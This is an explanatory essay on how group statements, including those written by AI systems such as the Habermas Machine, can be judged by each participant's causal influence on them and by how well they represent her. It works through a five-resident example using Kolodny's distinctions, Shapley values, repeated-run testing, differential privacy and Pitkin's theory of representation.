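# Influencing a group statement and being represented by it

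## Two questions a participant can ask about a group statement

A group statement is a single text offered as the view of a whole group. Juries, committees, diplomats and citizens' assemblies all produce them. Usually a chairperson or a clerk has drafted the text, but more recently researchers have built AI systems that turn participants' written opinions into one text that the whole group might accept. The aggregator is whatever produces the statement, whether a voting rule, a person or a piece of software.

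Take five residents whom the council asks whether to close their high street to cars. Each marks a position on a scale from −3 (against) to +3 (for) and writes a few lines of explanation. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev all stand at +2, because children would be safer. Eve stands at −3, because the shops would lose their deliveries. The council feeds the five opinions to an AI system, and this comes back:

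> We support closing the high street to cars because children would be safer there. Vans should still be able to reach the shops before ten in the morning.

After reading the group statement, Ana and Eve can each ask two questions. Did my input change the text? Does the text express what I think?

Ana wrote nothing that Ben, Chloe and Dev had not also written. If the system would have returned the same two sentences without her, her input changed nothing, yet the first sentence still states her view and her reason for it. If the sentence about vans is there only because Eve brought up deliveries, she changed the text, but she still opposes the closure and does not count herself among the "we" in "We support".

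A participant can ask how much a group statement depends on her input, which is her causal influence on it. She can also ask whether the statement's content represents her, regardless of what caused it.

### How an AI system writes the statement

The usual example of such a system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in October 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes it as a "caucus mediator", a go-between who meets each party in private before making a proposal to all of them. Participants never talk to one another directly.

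A round starts with a question of public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Groups in the experiments usually had five members. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, and most gave a position and a reason. The researchers also had members rate their agreement with a short position statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ana's +2 would be "agree" on this scale, and Eve's −3 would be "strongly disagree". The machine works from what people write, and the researchers used the ratings to measure changes of mind.

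The next steps use two language models. The first is a version of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, which the researchers trained further on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly. It takes all the opinions together as input and generates sixteen candidate drafts.

The second model is much smaller and deals with the participants one at a time. Given Eve's opinion and one of the drafts, it returns a score for how much Eve is likely to agree with that draft. Tessler and colleagues call it a personalised reward model. To train it, they collected participants' rankings of earlier statements, broke each ranking into pairs, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Write r(x, s) for the score of draft s with a person whose opinion is x. The probability that she prefers draft s to draft t is then

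P(s over t) = exp r(x, s) / [exp r(x, s) + exp r(x, t)].

Equal scores mean even odds, and a wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction. Sorting the sixteen drafts by score gives a predicted ranking for each person.

The machine then simulates an election before anyone has voted. It treats the predicted rankings as ballots, weights them equally, and counts them by the Schulze method, a ranked-choice rule that compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other head to head wins, and the rule has a further procedure for cases where the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). Near-identical drafts do not split the vote under this rule, which is useful when a single model has written all of them.

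Suppose the count is between three drafts about the high street. The first supports closing it to cars outright, the second supports closing it with a morning slot for delivery vans, and the third supports leaving it open to cars. The reward model predicts that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev would all rank the draft with the slot first, outright closure second and the open street last, while Eve would rank the open street first, the draft with the slot second and outright closure last. The draft with the slot beats outright closure by five to none and the open street by four to one, so it wins.

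Eve's paragraph was part of the drafting model's input, and her predicted ranking was one of the five ballots. Her ballot didn't change the result, since the same draft would have beaten either rival four to nil without it. But her paragraph did make a difference if no draft would have mentioned vans without it.

In the experiments, the machine ran this procedure several times to give participants a set of winning drafts. They ranked these drafts themselves, and a second Schulze count, using their actual rankings, picked the group's initial statement. Everyone then wrote a critique of it, again in private. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the initial statement to produce revised statements in the same way. The participants ranked these too, and finally chose between the initial winner and the revised one. The whole round took about fifteen minutes. In the experiment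 that compared the machine with human mediators, the statements averaged 126 words, longer than the two sentences about the high street.

Tessler and colleagues trained the system to produce statements that the members of a group would endorse, not to give each member the same causal influence. They did check afterwards how much weight minority opinions had carried.

One of their sessions ended with a real counterpart to Eve. The explainer *habermas machine*, posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces it from the supplementary materials of the *Science* article. Five people considered whether voting should be compulsory, in a session the researchers had adapted to compare four ways of generating statements. The first winning statement acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mainly opposed it, and recommended that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout.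 None of the five had proposed such investment. Participant 1 then dropped out of the critique stage, for unrecorded reasons, and the revised statements differed from the first only in small details. At the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people for not voting, and Participant 1 still dissented.

Both of the questions that Ana and Eve ask are hard to answer for the turnout proposal. No one had stated that view, so no one can point to it as her own opinion, though somebody's paragraph may have prompted it.

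### Correspondence and influence

Political philosophers had separated the two questions before any machine wrote group statements. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished correspondence from influence in political decisions in "Rule Over None I", a 2014 article about what justifies democracy. A decision corresponds to a person's choice or judgement when the two agree, however the decision came about. A person has influence over a decision when her choice or judgement helps produce it.

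A person can have correspondence without influence, or the reverse. A dictator may happen to choose what one of his subjects favours. The decision then corresponds to her preference, but she had no influence on it, because the dictator never asked her and would not have listened. In a fair election, a voter whom the majority outvotes has as much influence as anybody else, but the decision does not correspond to her choice.

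Kolodny divides influence into decisiveness, control and contributory influence. A person is decisive when the outcome would have been different had she alone chosen differently. She has control when the outcome would still follow her choice even if the others had chosen differently. A dictator has control, but a single voter in an ordinary election does not. Contributory influence is weaker than both. A person has it when her choice adds weight to one side, whether or not the weight turns out to matter, as when someone helps to push a car that the others could have moved without her. The losing voter had no control, and she was not decisive, because the result would have been the same if she had voted the other way. She did have contributory influence, because her vote added weight to her side.

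Ana is like the agreeable dictator's subject in that the statement matches her view but she was not decisive. But the council, unlike the dictator, asked for her opinion, which went into the process along with three others like it. It is disputed whether four people who agree have each contributed to the result when any three of them would have been enough.

Eve's position also differs somewhat from that of an outvoted voter. An election result records the losing side only in its tally, but a statement has many parts, so a participant can lose on the main point and still change the wording around it. If, as supposed above, Eve was decisive about the sentence on vans but not the one on closure, then "her influence on the statement" is ambiguous unless we specify which part we mean and what we are comparing. We could test her influence by leaving her opinion out, replacing it with a different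 one, or leaving out everybody who shares it, and these tests can give different answers.

Correspondence is also too narrow an idea for texts. It fits a yes-or-no decision, which either agrees with what a person favoured or does not, but a group statement can relate to a person's opinion in more than one way. "Represented" is broad enough to cover these. The statement may present a participant's opinion as the group's view, which is closest to Kolodny's correspondence. It may instead report her opinion as one that some members hold. If the text about the high street had included the line "One resident fears that the shops would lose deliveries", it would have included Eve's view without attributing it to the group. Or a participant may read the finished statement and accept it as made on her behalf, even if it is not what she would have written.

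### What makes "I was ignored" a complaint

Ana and Eve might each say "I was ignored" and mean different things. Ana could mean that nothing she wrote changed any of the wording. Eve could mean that a text now circulating in the name of all five residents supports what she opposes. Someone else might mean that nobody read her paragraph.

They may not even amount to a complaint in the sense that matters for judging the process. People often complain only to vent their unhappiness. An essay in the magazine The Point distinguishes venting, which relies on sympathy, from protest, which relies on the rights, duties, agreements and promises that hold between people. In *Can't Complain*, Norlock (2017) notes that philosophers have generally approved only of complaints that aim to put something right, and she rejects the prohibition on the other kind. So if Eve grumbles about the closure to a neighbour,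 she isn't necessarily being foolish, but she is not yet accusing anyone.

In the stricter sense, a complaint is a claim to have been wronged. *Wrongs without Rights* (2014), a Harvard philosophy dissertation, describes moral complaints this way. Wronging involves two parties. A council that wastes money on bad signage acts badly without wronging Eve in particular. If it promises to read her letter and throws it away unopened, it wrongs her. She is then entitled to an apology and some attempt to put things right, and it is up to her whether to forgive the council. A passer-by who hears the story can disapprove, but the council doesn't owe him an apology.

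A complaint of this sort rests on a claim that one person has on another. Wilson (2024), in *The Pecking Order*, a review of Kolodny's 2023 book of the same name, sets out Kolodny's account. If Eve has a claim on the council, the council has a reason of "special stringency or priority" to satisfy it, and if it fails to, she typically has grounds for complaint. To turn "I was ignored" into a complaint, a participant must therefore be able to say what she had a claim to and on whom.

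The second part is easier to answer. She addresses the complaint to the council, which asked the question, chose the AI system and published the result as the residents' view, and to anyone who set the system up for the council. She doesn't address it to Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, even though their opinion prevailed, because they only answered the council's question. She doesn't address it to the software either, because the council decided to use it and can explain how it works, run it again or drop it.

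Disappointment requires much less, only an outcome the person did not want. Eve may be sorry that the statement favours closure, and she would be just as sorry if everyone involved had done nothing wrong. Ana got the outcome she wanted, so she has no reason to be disappointed, but she might still have a complaint.

Having a good complaint is also different from voicing one. Eve might sincerely accuse the council of ignoring her when an official had in fact read her paragraph carefully. A resident whose paragraph was lost in a failed upload might have a good complaint and never find out.

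It is harder to say what a participant has a claim to. She might have a claim to some causal influence on the statement, to representation in it, or only to having somebody read her opinion and weigh it on its merits. Jeffrey Howard, a political philosopher at University College London, raises a closely related problem about voting. He asks what kind of complaint people could have if a state gives them less opportunity than others to influence political decisions. He thinks Kolodny pressed the point persuasively in 2014. Kolodny went through the reasons a citizen might have for feeling insulted by her exclusion from politics and, by Howard's account, argued that none of them was enough to explain why democracy is valuable.

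## Measuring one person's causal influence

Neither Ana nor Eve can tell how much she influenced the statement from reading it alone, because influence depends on what the text would have been otherwise. How the process felt is also a poor guide. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people divided real donations between charities after five-minute chats in groups of three, mostly with an AI facilitator taking part. People preferred the rounds with a facilitator, mainly because they seemed more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points.

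To find out who changed the statement, the council has to run the process again with something altered.

### Three tests on five residents

In the removal test, the council leaves out one participant's input, runs the aggregator again and compares the new statement with the original. The difference is her marginal influence. In the replacement test, the council keeps her in the group but replaces her input with a different view. In the bloc test, it leaves out everyone who holds the same view.

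The results depend heavily on the aggregator, so we start with four simple ones. Three of them turn the residents' positions (+2 for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, −3 for Eve) into one position for the group. An average adds the positions up and divides by five. A median puts them in order and takes the middle one. A minimax rule makes the greatest distance from any resident as small as possible, so it always picks the point halfway between the two extremes. The fourth aggregator ignores positions and lists every distinct reason the residents gave.

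The table gives the size of the change under each test. In the replacement test, Ana switches to Eve's position and reason, or Eve switches to Ana's.

| Aggregator | Group statement | Remove Ana | Remove Eve | Replace Ana | Replace Eve | Remove all four at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Median | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Smallest greatest distance | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
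| List of distinct reasons | child safety, deliveries | nothing lost | one reason lost | nothing lost | one reason lost | one reason lost |

Eve is a bloc of one, so for her the bloc test and the removal test are the same.

The median is the clearest case of overdetermination, where an outcome has more than enough causes and removing any one of them changes nothing. No single resident can move the median by leaving or by switching sides. The council would have to leave out three of the four people at +2 to move it. But together those four people make a difference of five points, the largest in the table. A council that ran only the removal test would conclude that nobody had influenced this statement.

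Under both the rule of smallest greatest distance and the list, Eve alone makes as much difference as the other four combined. These aggregators depend on which views are present, not on how many people hold each one.

In the replacement test, somebody has to choose the new view, and the result means little unless we know which view was chosen. If Eve moves only from −3 to −2, the average rises by 0.2 and the smallest-greatest-distance compromise by 0.5, compared with 1.0 and 2.5 when she switched all the way to +2.

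Removing a person also makes the group smaller, which complicates the removal test. Suppose the council printed only those reasons that at least four residents gave. With all five taking part, the statement would mention child safety. Without Ana, it would mention nothing, because only three people would have given that reason. The same is true of Ben, Chloe and Dev. Removing Eve would change nothing, because her reason never met the threshold. This reverses the last row of the table, though the residents' opinions are the same. If a fifth resident had also mentioned child safety, Ana would again not be decisive. Voting theorists deal with this dependence on other people's choices by treating decisiveness as a probability.

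None of the tests measures whether a participant changed the statement in the direction she wanted. Including her always moves an average toward her position, but it may not do the same for a text. Eve's paragraph might lead an AI system to add "Fears about deliveries are exaggerated", which would give her a large marginal influence but make the statement worse in her view.

### Why an average moves most for the person furthest from it

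The average gives each of the five residents a weight of one fifth, but removing Eve moves it four times as far as removing Ana. A short derivation shows why.

Write s for the group's average, n for the number of people and x for one person's position. All the positions add up to ns. Without the person at x they add up to ns − x, shared among n − 1 people, so the statement shifts by

(ns − x)/(n − 1) − s = (s − x)/(n − 1).

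For Ana this is (1 − 2)/4 = −0.25, and for Eve it is (1 + 3)/4 = +1, so the average would be lower without Ana and higher without Eve. Since n is the same for everyone, any difference in marginal influence comes from s − x, the distance between the person and the result. A sixth resident at exactly +1 would have no marginal influence, despite having the same weight as everyone else.

The gap widens in bigger groups. With 99 people at +2 and one at −3, the average is 1.95. Removing one of the 99 shifts it by 0.05/99, or about 0.0005. Removing the dissenter shifts it by 4.95/99, or 0.05, so her marginal influence is 99 times that of any one of the others. In general, when k people share one position and one person holds another, removing that person moves the average k times as far as removing any one of the k.

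The replacement test shows that this is not favouritism towards the dissenter. Changing someone's position from x to y moves an average by (y − x)/n, whatever positions the others hold. In the group of 100, switching any one person to the other side's position moves the result by 5/100, or 0.05, whether she started with the 99 or alone. So for an average, the replacement test reflects the equal weights, while the removal test also reflects how unusual each person's view is. The replacement test, with the same size of switch for everyone, is therefore the right one for checking whether the council gave people an equal say.

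Statisticians have a well-known version of the removal test. In 1977 R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure, now called Cook's distance, of how far the results of a regression move when the analyst drops one data point. (A regression fits a line or a similar formula to data.) It depends on two features of the point. Its residual, e, is the gap between the observed value and the fitted one. Its leverage, h, is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the fit at that point depends on the point's own value. With p for the number of coefficients in the formula and v for the estimated variance of the residuals, Cook's distance is

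D = [e² / (p × v)] × [h / (1 − h)²].

An average is the simplest regression, with one coefficient and the same fitted value for everybody. Each person's leverage is therefore 1/n, or 0.2 for these residents. The residuals are 1 for each of the four and −4 for Eve, so v is 20/4, or 5. Ana's Cook's distance is about 0.06 and Eve's is exactly 1. Many textbooks advise looking more closely at a point when its distance reaches 1.

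Leverage here corresponds to the weight the council gives each person, and the residual corresponds to her disagreement with the result. In most regressions, leverage varies too. In a study of income and age, one 95-year-old among people in their twenties would have high leverage regardless of her income. A statistician who finds a point with a large Cook's distance checks it for errors or tries a method that outliers affect less, such as one based on the median. She doesn't conclude that the method favored the outlier. Eve's high score likewise shows that she is far from the others and that the rule responds to distance. The council could still have treated all five alike.

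### When a lone dissenter has influence

A lone dissenter has high marginal influence when the aggregator seeks consensus or coverage. If it looks for a compromise that nobody finds intolerable, the person who objects most sets one end of the range of acceptable statements. If it tries to include every point anybody made, a point that only one person made would be missing without her.

A lone dissenter has no influence under majority rule. The same is true of the median when more than half the group share a position, because that position is then the median, however extreme the others are. With an average, she can pull the result towards her position, but by less as the group grows.

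Real systems mix these approaches. An earlier DeepMind system, from 2022, could choose drafts solely by the predicted approval of the most dissenting participant, which is close to the rule of minimizing the greatest distance. The Habermas Machine combines majority rule with some coverage. Eve could not change the result of its simulated election, but a reason that only she gave could still appear in the drafts.

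Eve's marginal influence also depends heavily on her being the only dissenter. Suppose a sixth resident, Fay, agrees with her in every respect. The smallest-greatest-distance compromise is still −0.5, and the list still has the same two reasons. But the council would now get the same results without Eve, because Fay shares her view. Eve's marginal influence therefore falls from 2.5 points to zero under the compromise, and from one reason to none under the list. Under the average, it falls only from 1.0 to 0.67. The bloc test for Eve and Fay together still gives 2.5 points under the compromise and one reason under the list.

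This result is odd if marginal influence is supposed to be what a participant wants. Eve's view has gained support and the statement has not moved against her, but by the removal test she has gone from having the most influence in the group to having none. Ana had no influence from the start because of Ben, Chloe and Dev.

### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

The removal test gives each of the four residents at +2 no credit for the reason they share, while the bloc test gives all of it to the four as a unit. In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide such credit. He was studying cooperative games, in which players create value together and have to split it.

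To apply his method, the council first has to decide what every subgroup would have been worth by itself. For the list, the obvious measure is the number of distinct reasons its members gave. Ana alone is worth 1, Ana and Ben together are still worth 1, Ana and Eve are worth 2, and a group with no members is worth 0.

Suppose the residents hand in their paragraphs one at a time, in random order, and each gets credit for whatever they add to the list. Eve adds deliveries wherever she falls in the order, so she always gets 1. The first of the other four to hand in a paragraph adds child safety and gets 1, and the remaining three add nothing. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are equally likely to be first among the four, so they get 1/4 each when averaged over all the orders.

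The general formula counts the same thing by subgroups. Write v(S) for the value of a subgroup S. For a participant i, take each subgroup S that does not include her, find what she would add to it, v(S with i) − v(S), and multiply by the probability that exactly those people arrive before her:

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where |S| is the number of people in S. Ana adds something in only two cases. Either nobody has arrived before her, which has probability 1/5, or only Eve has, which has probability 1/20. These add up to 1/4.

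The five residents' shares add up to 2, the length of the list. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) explain in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that this is one of four conditions that together uniquely define the Shapley value. The others are that people who always contribute equally get equal shares, that someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and that shares from separate tasks can be added together.

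Ye and Yoganarasimhan want to pay the people whose writing goes into AI summaries, and they reject the removal test because it undervalues duplicate content. In their example, two documents have the same excellent content and a third is useless. Leaving out either good document barely worsens the summary, so both score about zero on the test. A platform that dropped both because of these scores would be left with a worthless summary.

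One study applied the Shapley value to Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two questions for each product. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the eight most relevant reviews, then scored the summary from 0 to 10 for how well it covered the product's key characteristics. For a question about a games controller's quality, a review comparing it with other versions had a Shapley value of 1.83, while one mostly about shipping and presents had a value of 0.17.

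These figures measure how much each review improved the summary in the scorer's opinion, not how much it changed the summary. The researchers note that a document can have a negative value if it makes the summary worse. For a group statement, someone would have to decide what counts as value, and the choice could favour Ana or Eve. If the council valued the number of reasons, Eve would get 1 and Ana 1/4. If it valued the number of residents who endorsed the text, Eve might get very little for a reason that only she held.

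The method is also expensive. Eight reviews form 255 subgroups, each needing its own summary, and Ye and Yoganarasimhan put the cost at about $1.30 per question. A hundred participants would form more than 10³⁰ subgroups. They reduce this number by grouping documents with similar content, calculating the Shapley value of each group as if it were one player, and splitting the result equally within the group. This shortcut happens to be exact for the five residents. Child safety and deliveries are worth 1 each, and the four residents who raised child safety get a quarter each. The council needs to look at only three subgroups instead of 31.

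Dividing credit this way gives people a reason to submit copies. Suppose Dev sends his paragraph a second time under the name Dan. Five entries now mention child safety and each gets 1/5, so Dev gets 2/5 instead of 1/4. Ana, Ben and Chloe each drop from 1/4 to 1/5. Eve still gets 1, and the list is no better.

Researchers have found the same effect in data valuation, the problem of working out how much each supplier's data contributed to a machine-learning model. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes an experiment with two parties supplying pictures of handwritten digits. One had zeros and eights, and the other had twos and eights and made up to four copies of its whole dataset. When the researchers measured value by the accuracy of the resulting model, the copying party's combined Shapley value rose with every copy and the other party's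 fell. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a firm that repackages other people's data takes part of the value from those who created it.

The asymmetric version gives the original creators all the value of the original data and gives the copier only the value of any improvement the copies bring. That requires knowing who came first, which makes little sense for Ana and Ben, who wrote their paragraphs at the same time. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a modified Shapley value and the older Banzhaf value both remove the incentive to copy. A person's Banzhaf value is the average of what she adds to every possible subgroup of the others, with each subgroup counted equally.

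Ana adds child safety only to the one in eight subgroups that contain none of Ben, Chloe and Dev, so her Banzhaf value on the list is 1/8. Dev's value is also 1/8. If he also sends in Dan's copy, each of his two entries gets 1/16, so his total is still 1/8 and he gains nothing by copying. The drawback is that the residents' values no longer add up to the length of the list. They total 1.5 for a list of two reasons.

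Data markets have good reason to treat duplicates as waste or fraud, since a second copy of a picture adds almost nothing to a model's training. But Ben is not a copy of Ana, and a list of distinct reasons doesn't show that four residents independently think the closure would protect children, which is information the council asked for. The quarter share reflects this loss. If 99 people had given the same reason, each would have got 1/99. No formula for splitting a total can settle whether people who agree each cause the whole statement, part of it, or none of it.

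### Testing a language model

With an average or a median, the council can run the aggregator twice and attribute any difference in the results to the change in input. A language model chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs on identical opinions may produce different statements. Engineers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but they can't remove it entirely this way. Ye and Yoganarasimhan had GPT-4o generate the same summaries ten times and compared their meanings on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.98 at a temperature of zero and 0.73 at a temperature of one.

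So the council has to run the system many times with Ana and many times without her, and compare how often each result comes up. A new sentence in a single run without her doesn't show that she made the difference. Suppose the sentence about vans appears in 18 of 20 runs with all five residents, 3 of 20 without Eve, and 17 of 20 without Ana. Eve's paragraph clearly matters to that sentence, but the drop from 18 to 17 without Ana could easily be due to chance.

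Comparing a single run with Ana to a single run without her would often mislead. If the sentence appears 90% of the time whether or not she takes part, then in 18% of comparisons it will still appear in one run but not the other, suggesting an influence that she doesn't have.

Small influences take many runs to detect. Suppose that leaving Ana out lowers the frequency of the sentence from 90% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, the council would need about 680 runs with her and as many without. For the group of 100, suppose that an AI system behaved like an average, except that its position varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. Detecting the dissenter's shift of 0.05 would take about 1,600 runs on each side, and detecting the 0.0005 shift of one of the 99 would take more than 15 million. A test that finds no influence for a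 member of a large majority therefore doesn't show that she had none.

The scoring may also add noise. In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's experiments, about 53% of the variation in scores came from rewriting the summary and 47% from asking the model to score the same summary again. In one test, they scored every summary twice, and averaging over two summaries instead of one cut the variance of the Shapley values from 0.15 to 0.03.

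The council must also shuffle the opinions. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that models tend to adopt the vocabulary and line of argument of the first document in their input. If Ana's paragraph comes first, leaving it out moves Ben's to the top, and that move may itself change the statement. Using random orders in both sets of runs separates Ana's influence from the effect of coming first. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) mentions that researchers behind a British experiment on AI-written consensus statements put the opinions into about 20 random orders per question, partly for this reason.

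More runs would not remove another difficulty. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about streets and traffic, so it might well write that closing a road to cars makes it safer for children even if no resident had mentioned children. The bloc test on Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev could then show that their shared reason made no difference, even though all four gave it and it appears in the text.

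Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this problem in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. Context attribution is the task of scoring each passage in a model's input for its importance to the response, and many methods for it approximate the removal test. They tested four methods on models before and after extra training on material that overlapped with the input. A passage that supported the answer could score near zero once the model had also learned its content in training. On one model, Llama 3 8B, the passage rankings before and after training overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A low score alone therefore does not show whether a passage was irrelevant or redundant.

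Keeping the statement fixed avoids random rewriting. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, apply the replacement test to one fact at a time. They change the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and leave the finished summary alone. Then they calculate the probability the model assigns to that exact summary, word by word, given each version of the source. If the summary contains the fact, changing the source should make the summary less probable. They average the drop over up to three replacements, because any one might be unusual.

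Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries, one including the fact in question and the other omitting it. Depending on the model, the method ranked a summary that omitted its fact as the more likely omission 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting unrelated text from the source gave results close to guessing. The method's weakness is that rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning also changed the score. When the researchers subtracted this effect from their single-replacement scores, the success rate was only 59% to 62%. If the council used the method on Ana's paragraph, it would partly be measuring whether the statement used her words.

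*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes running the removal test on each clause of an AI-written group statement. Software would split the statement into clauses and find the contributions that most resemble each one. It would then regenerate the clauses without those contributions, a step Zaghouani calls knockout regeneration. A participant could ask which clauses her contribution influenced and get an answer with a margin of error, such as a confidence of 0.78 ± 0.09. The proposal is a blueprint and includes a plan for evaluating it.

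The software's confidence score rises when resemblance and the removal test agree. This would work well for Eve, because her paragraph resembles the sentence about vans, and that sentence disappears when her paragraph is removed. Ana's paragraph closely resembles the first sentence, but removing it changes nothing, so the software would report low confidence about the clause that best matches her view. Removing similar contributions together would help, except where the model would have written the same thing without them.

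Other tools trace claims to sources without testing what caused them. *Traceable by Design* (2026) presents software for analysing responses to a European Union consultation on consumer law. The software attaches a word-for-word quotation from a submission to every claim it extracts, so a reader can check that somebody said it. The same kind of link could connect the sentence about child safety to Ana's paragraph or to Ben's, and either link would be accurate whether or not Ana or Ben had changed anything.

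### Limiting everyone's influence on purpose

Some designers aim for a small result on the removal test, though a participant might regret one. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy, a standard for publishing results about a group without revealing much about any member. It requires that the published result be almost as likely without a given person's data as with it.

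More exactly, a random process satisfies the standard at level ε if, for any person and any set of possible outputs,

P(output in the set, with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(output in the set, without her data),

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. At ε = 0.1, nobody's participation can make any output more than about 11% likelier. A variant compares her data with any other data she might have given. These are the removal and replacement tests turned into a rule that every possible participant must pass.

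A designer usually meets the standard by adding random noise. On a scale from −3 to +3, one person can change the average for n people by at most 6/n, so the noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size. For 100 people and ε = 1, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.085, enough to hide the dissenter's 0.05. For five residents, the standard deviation is about 1.7, which would make the published average nearly useless.

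The standard especially restricts lists of reasons. If deliveries would never be listed without Eve, they can't be listed with her either, because her participation can multiply that probability of zero by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, a language model that mentioned vans in 15% of runs without her could mention them in no more than about 17% with her. In the example above, the rate rose from 15% to 90%. Anyone in the street who knew that only Eve depended on deliveries could tell from the statement that she had taken part, and roughly what she had written. The guarantee protects her from this privacy risk, but it does so by removing her distinctive contribution.

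Larger blocs can influence the output more, because the limit on each person's influence multiplies as people are added. At ε = 0.1, four people together can make an output up to 1.5 times as likely, and 99 people can make it up to about 20,000 times as likely. A differentially private statement can therefore closely follow the opinions of a large majority while depending very little on any one member. If the council adopted such a system, Ana could truthfully say that her paragraph had made almost no difference, and so could every other participant.

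## What it is to be represented by a statement

Even if Ana's paragraph changed nothing, the council could tell her that the statement represents her, and she could fairly ask in what sense. The possible answers are match, mention and endorsement, and a statement can represent her in one of these senses but not another.

### Match, mention and endorsement

A statement matches a participant's view when it asserts, as the group's view, what she thinks. The council needs only the statement and her opinion to check this. "We support closing the high street to cars because children would be safer there" gives Ana's position and her reason. The sentence about vans neither matches nor contradicts her view, because she wrote nothing about vans.

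Eve is against the closure because the shops would lose their deliveries. The statement's first sentence contradicts her. She presumably agrees with the second that vans should be able to reach the shops, but for her that is a reason to keep the street open, while the statement makes it a condition of closing the street. Counting this as half a match because she agrees with one of the two sentences would greatly overstate how well the statement represents her. A fair test has to consider how much each point matters to her and what she thinks follows from it.

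A statement mentions a participant's view when it reports that some members hold that view. The council's text doesn't mention Eve's view. Her paragraph probably prompted the sentence about vans, but no reader could tell from that sentence that anybody opposed the closure.

A participant endorses the statement if she reads it and accepts it as speaking for her, so the council has to ask her. Ana may well say yes. She may also say no, even though the main sentence matches her view, because the vans would be in the street before ten, when children walk to school.

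Eve, by contrast, might feel that she had a fair hearing and lost, and accept the text as the group's without changing her mind. In their account of the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process, in a kind of "settled disagreement". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) links the machine's aim to the linguistic idea of common ground, which consists of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply.

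### Does a report of Eve's view represent her?

Suppose the council adds a clause to the end of the statement: "Some members worry about deliveries."

A statement can report a view without endorsing it, just as a newspaper can quote an opposition politician without speaking for her. The clause would be just as true if the other four residents thought the worry silly. The statement still begins "We support", and that "we" includes Eve.

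The clause also misrepresents Eve, who opposes the closure and stands at −3. A keen supporter could worry about deliveries too, so a reader would probably think the clause describes a reservation among people who support the closure. "Some members" could mean one person or four.

The council could write this instead:

> Four of us support closing the high street to cars because children would be safer there. One of us opposes it because the shops would lose their deliveries.

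Eve can agree with every word of the text. It gives her position, her reason and the size of her side, and it no longer attributes to her a view she rejects. It is still a mention and not a match, because it doesn't assert that the street should stay open, but this kind of mention represents her. Similarly, a judge who disagrees with the majority can publish a dissent under her own name, and nobody then reads the court's judgment as her opinion.

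The new wording costs Ana something, because her view is now only the view of four members.

| Text | Ana's view of the closure | Eve's view of the closure |
|---|---|---|
| "We support closing the high street…" | match | absent |
| The same, plus "Some members worry about deliveries" | match | one concern mentioned, her opposition absent |
| "Four of us support… One of us opposes…" | mention | mention |

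The council's statement can't match both women's views on the closure, because those views contradict each other. The council has to either speak for Ana's side as "we" or report both sides.

### Authorising someone to speak

Lawyers, delegates and members of parliament also represent people, often in words that those people would not have chosen. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "representation". One is authorisation, which she traced to Thomas Hobbes. On this view, someone represents me if I have given him the right to act for me. His actions then count as mine and bind me, whatever I think of them.

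Suppose all five residents had agreed in advance that the winning text would go out in their names. Eve would then have authorised the statement, and it would represent her in Hobbes's sense even though it contradicts her view and she refuses to endorse it. She would have authorised it before it existed, whereas she could endorse it only after reading it. Answering the council's question neither authorises nor endorses the statement. Eve may have thought she was giving the council information rather than appointing a spokesman.

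Pitkin found this view incomplete. Authorisation settles who may speak but not whether he does it well, so by this standard a delegate who ignores his constituents represents them as fully as one who consults them every week. She made a similar objection to the view that a representative is simply someone who must answer for his conduct afterwards. She argued instead that political representatives act in the interests of the people they represent, and in a way that responds to them. When a representative goes against their wishes, he needs a good reason that he could give them.

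A printed text can't respond to anyone, so in this sense only the council or its officials could represent Eve. Pitkin's category of descriptive representation fits texts better. An assembly can represent a country by resembling it, as a portrait resembles a sitter. The text with four supporters and one opponent represents the residents in this way.

### Representing groups in proportion to their size

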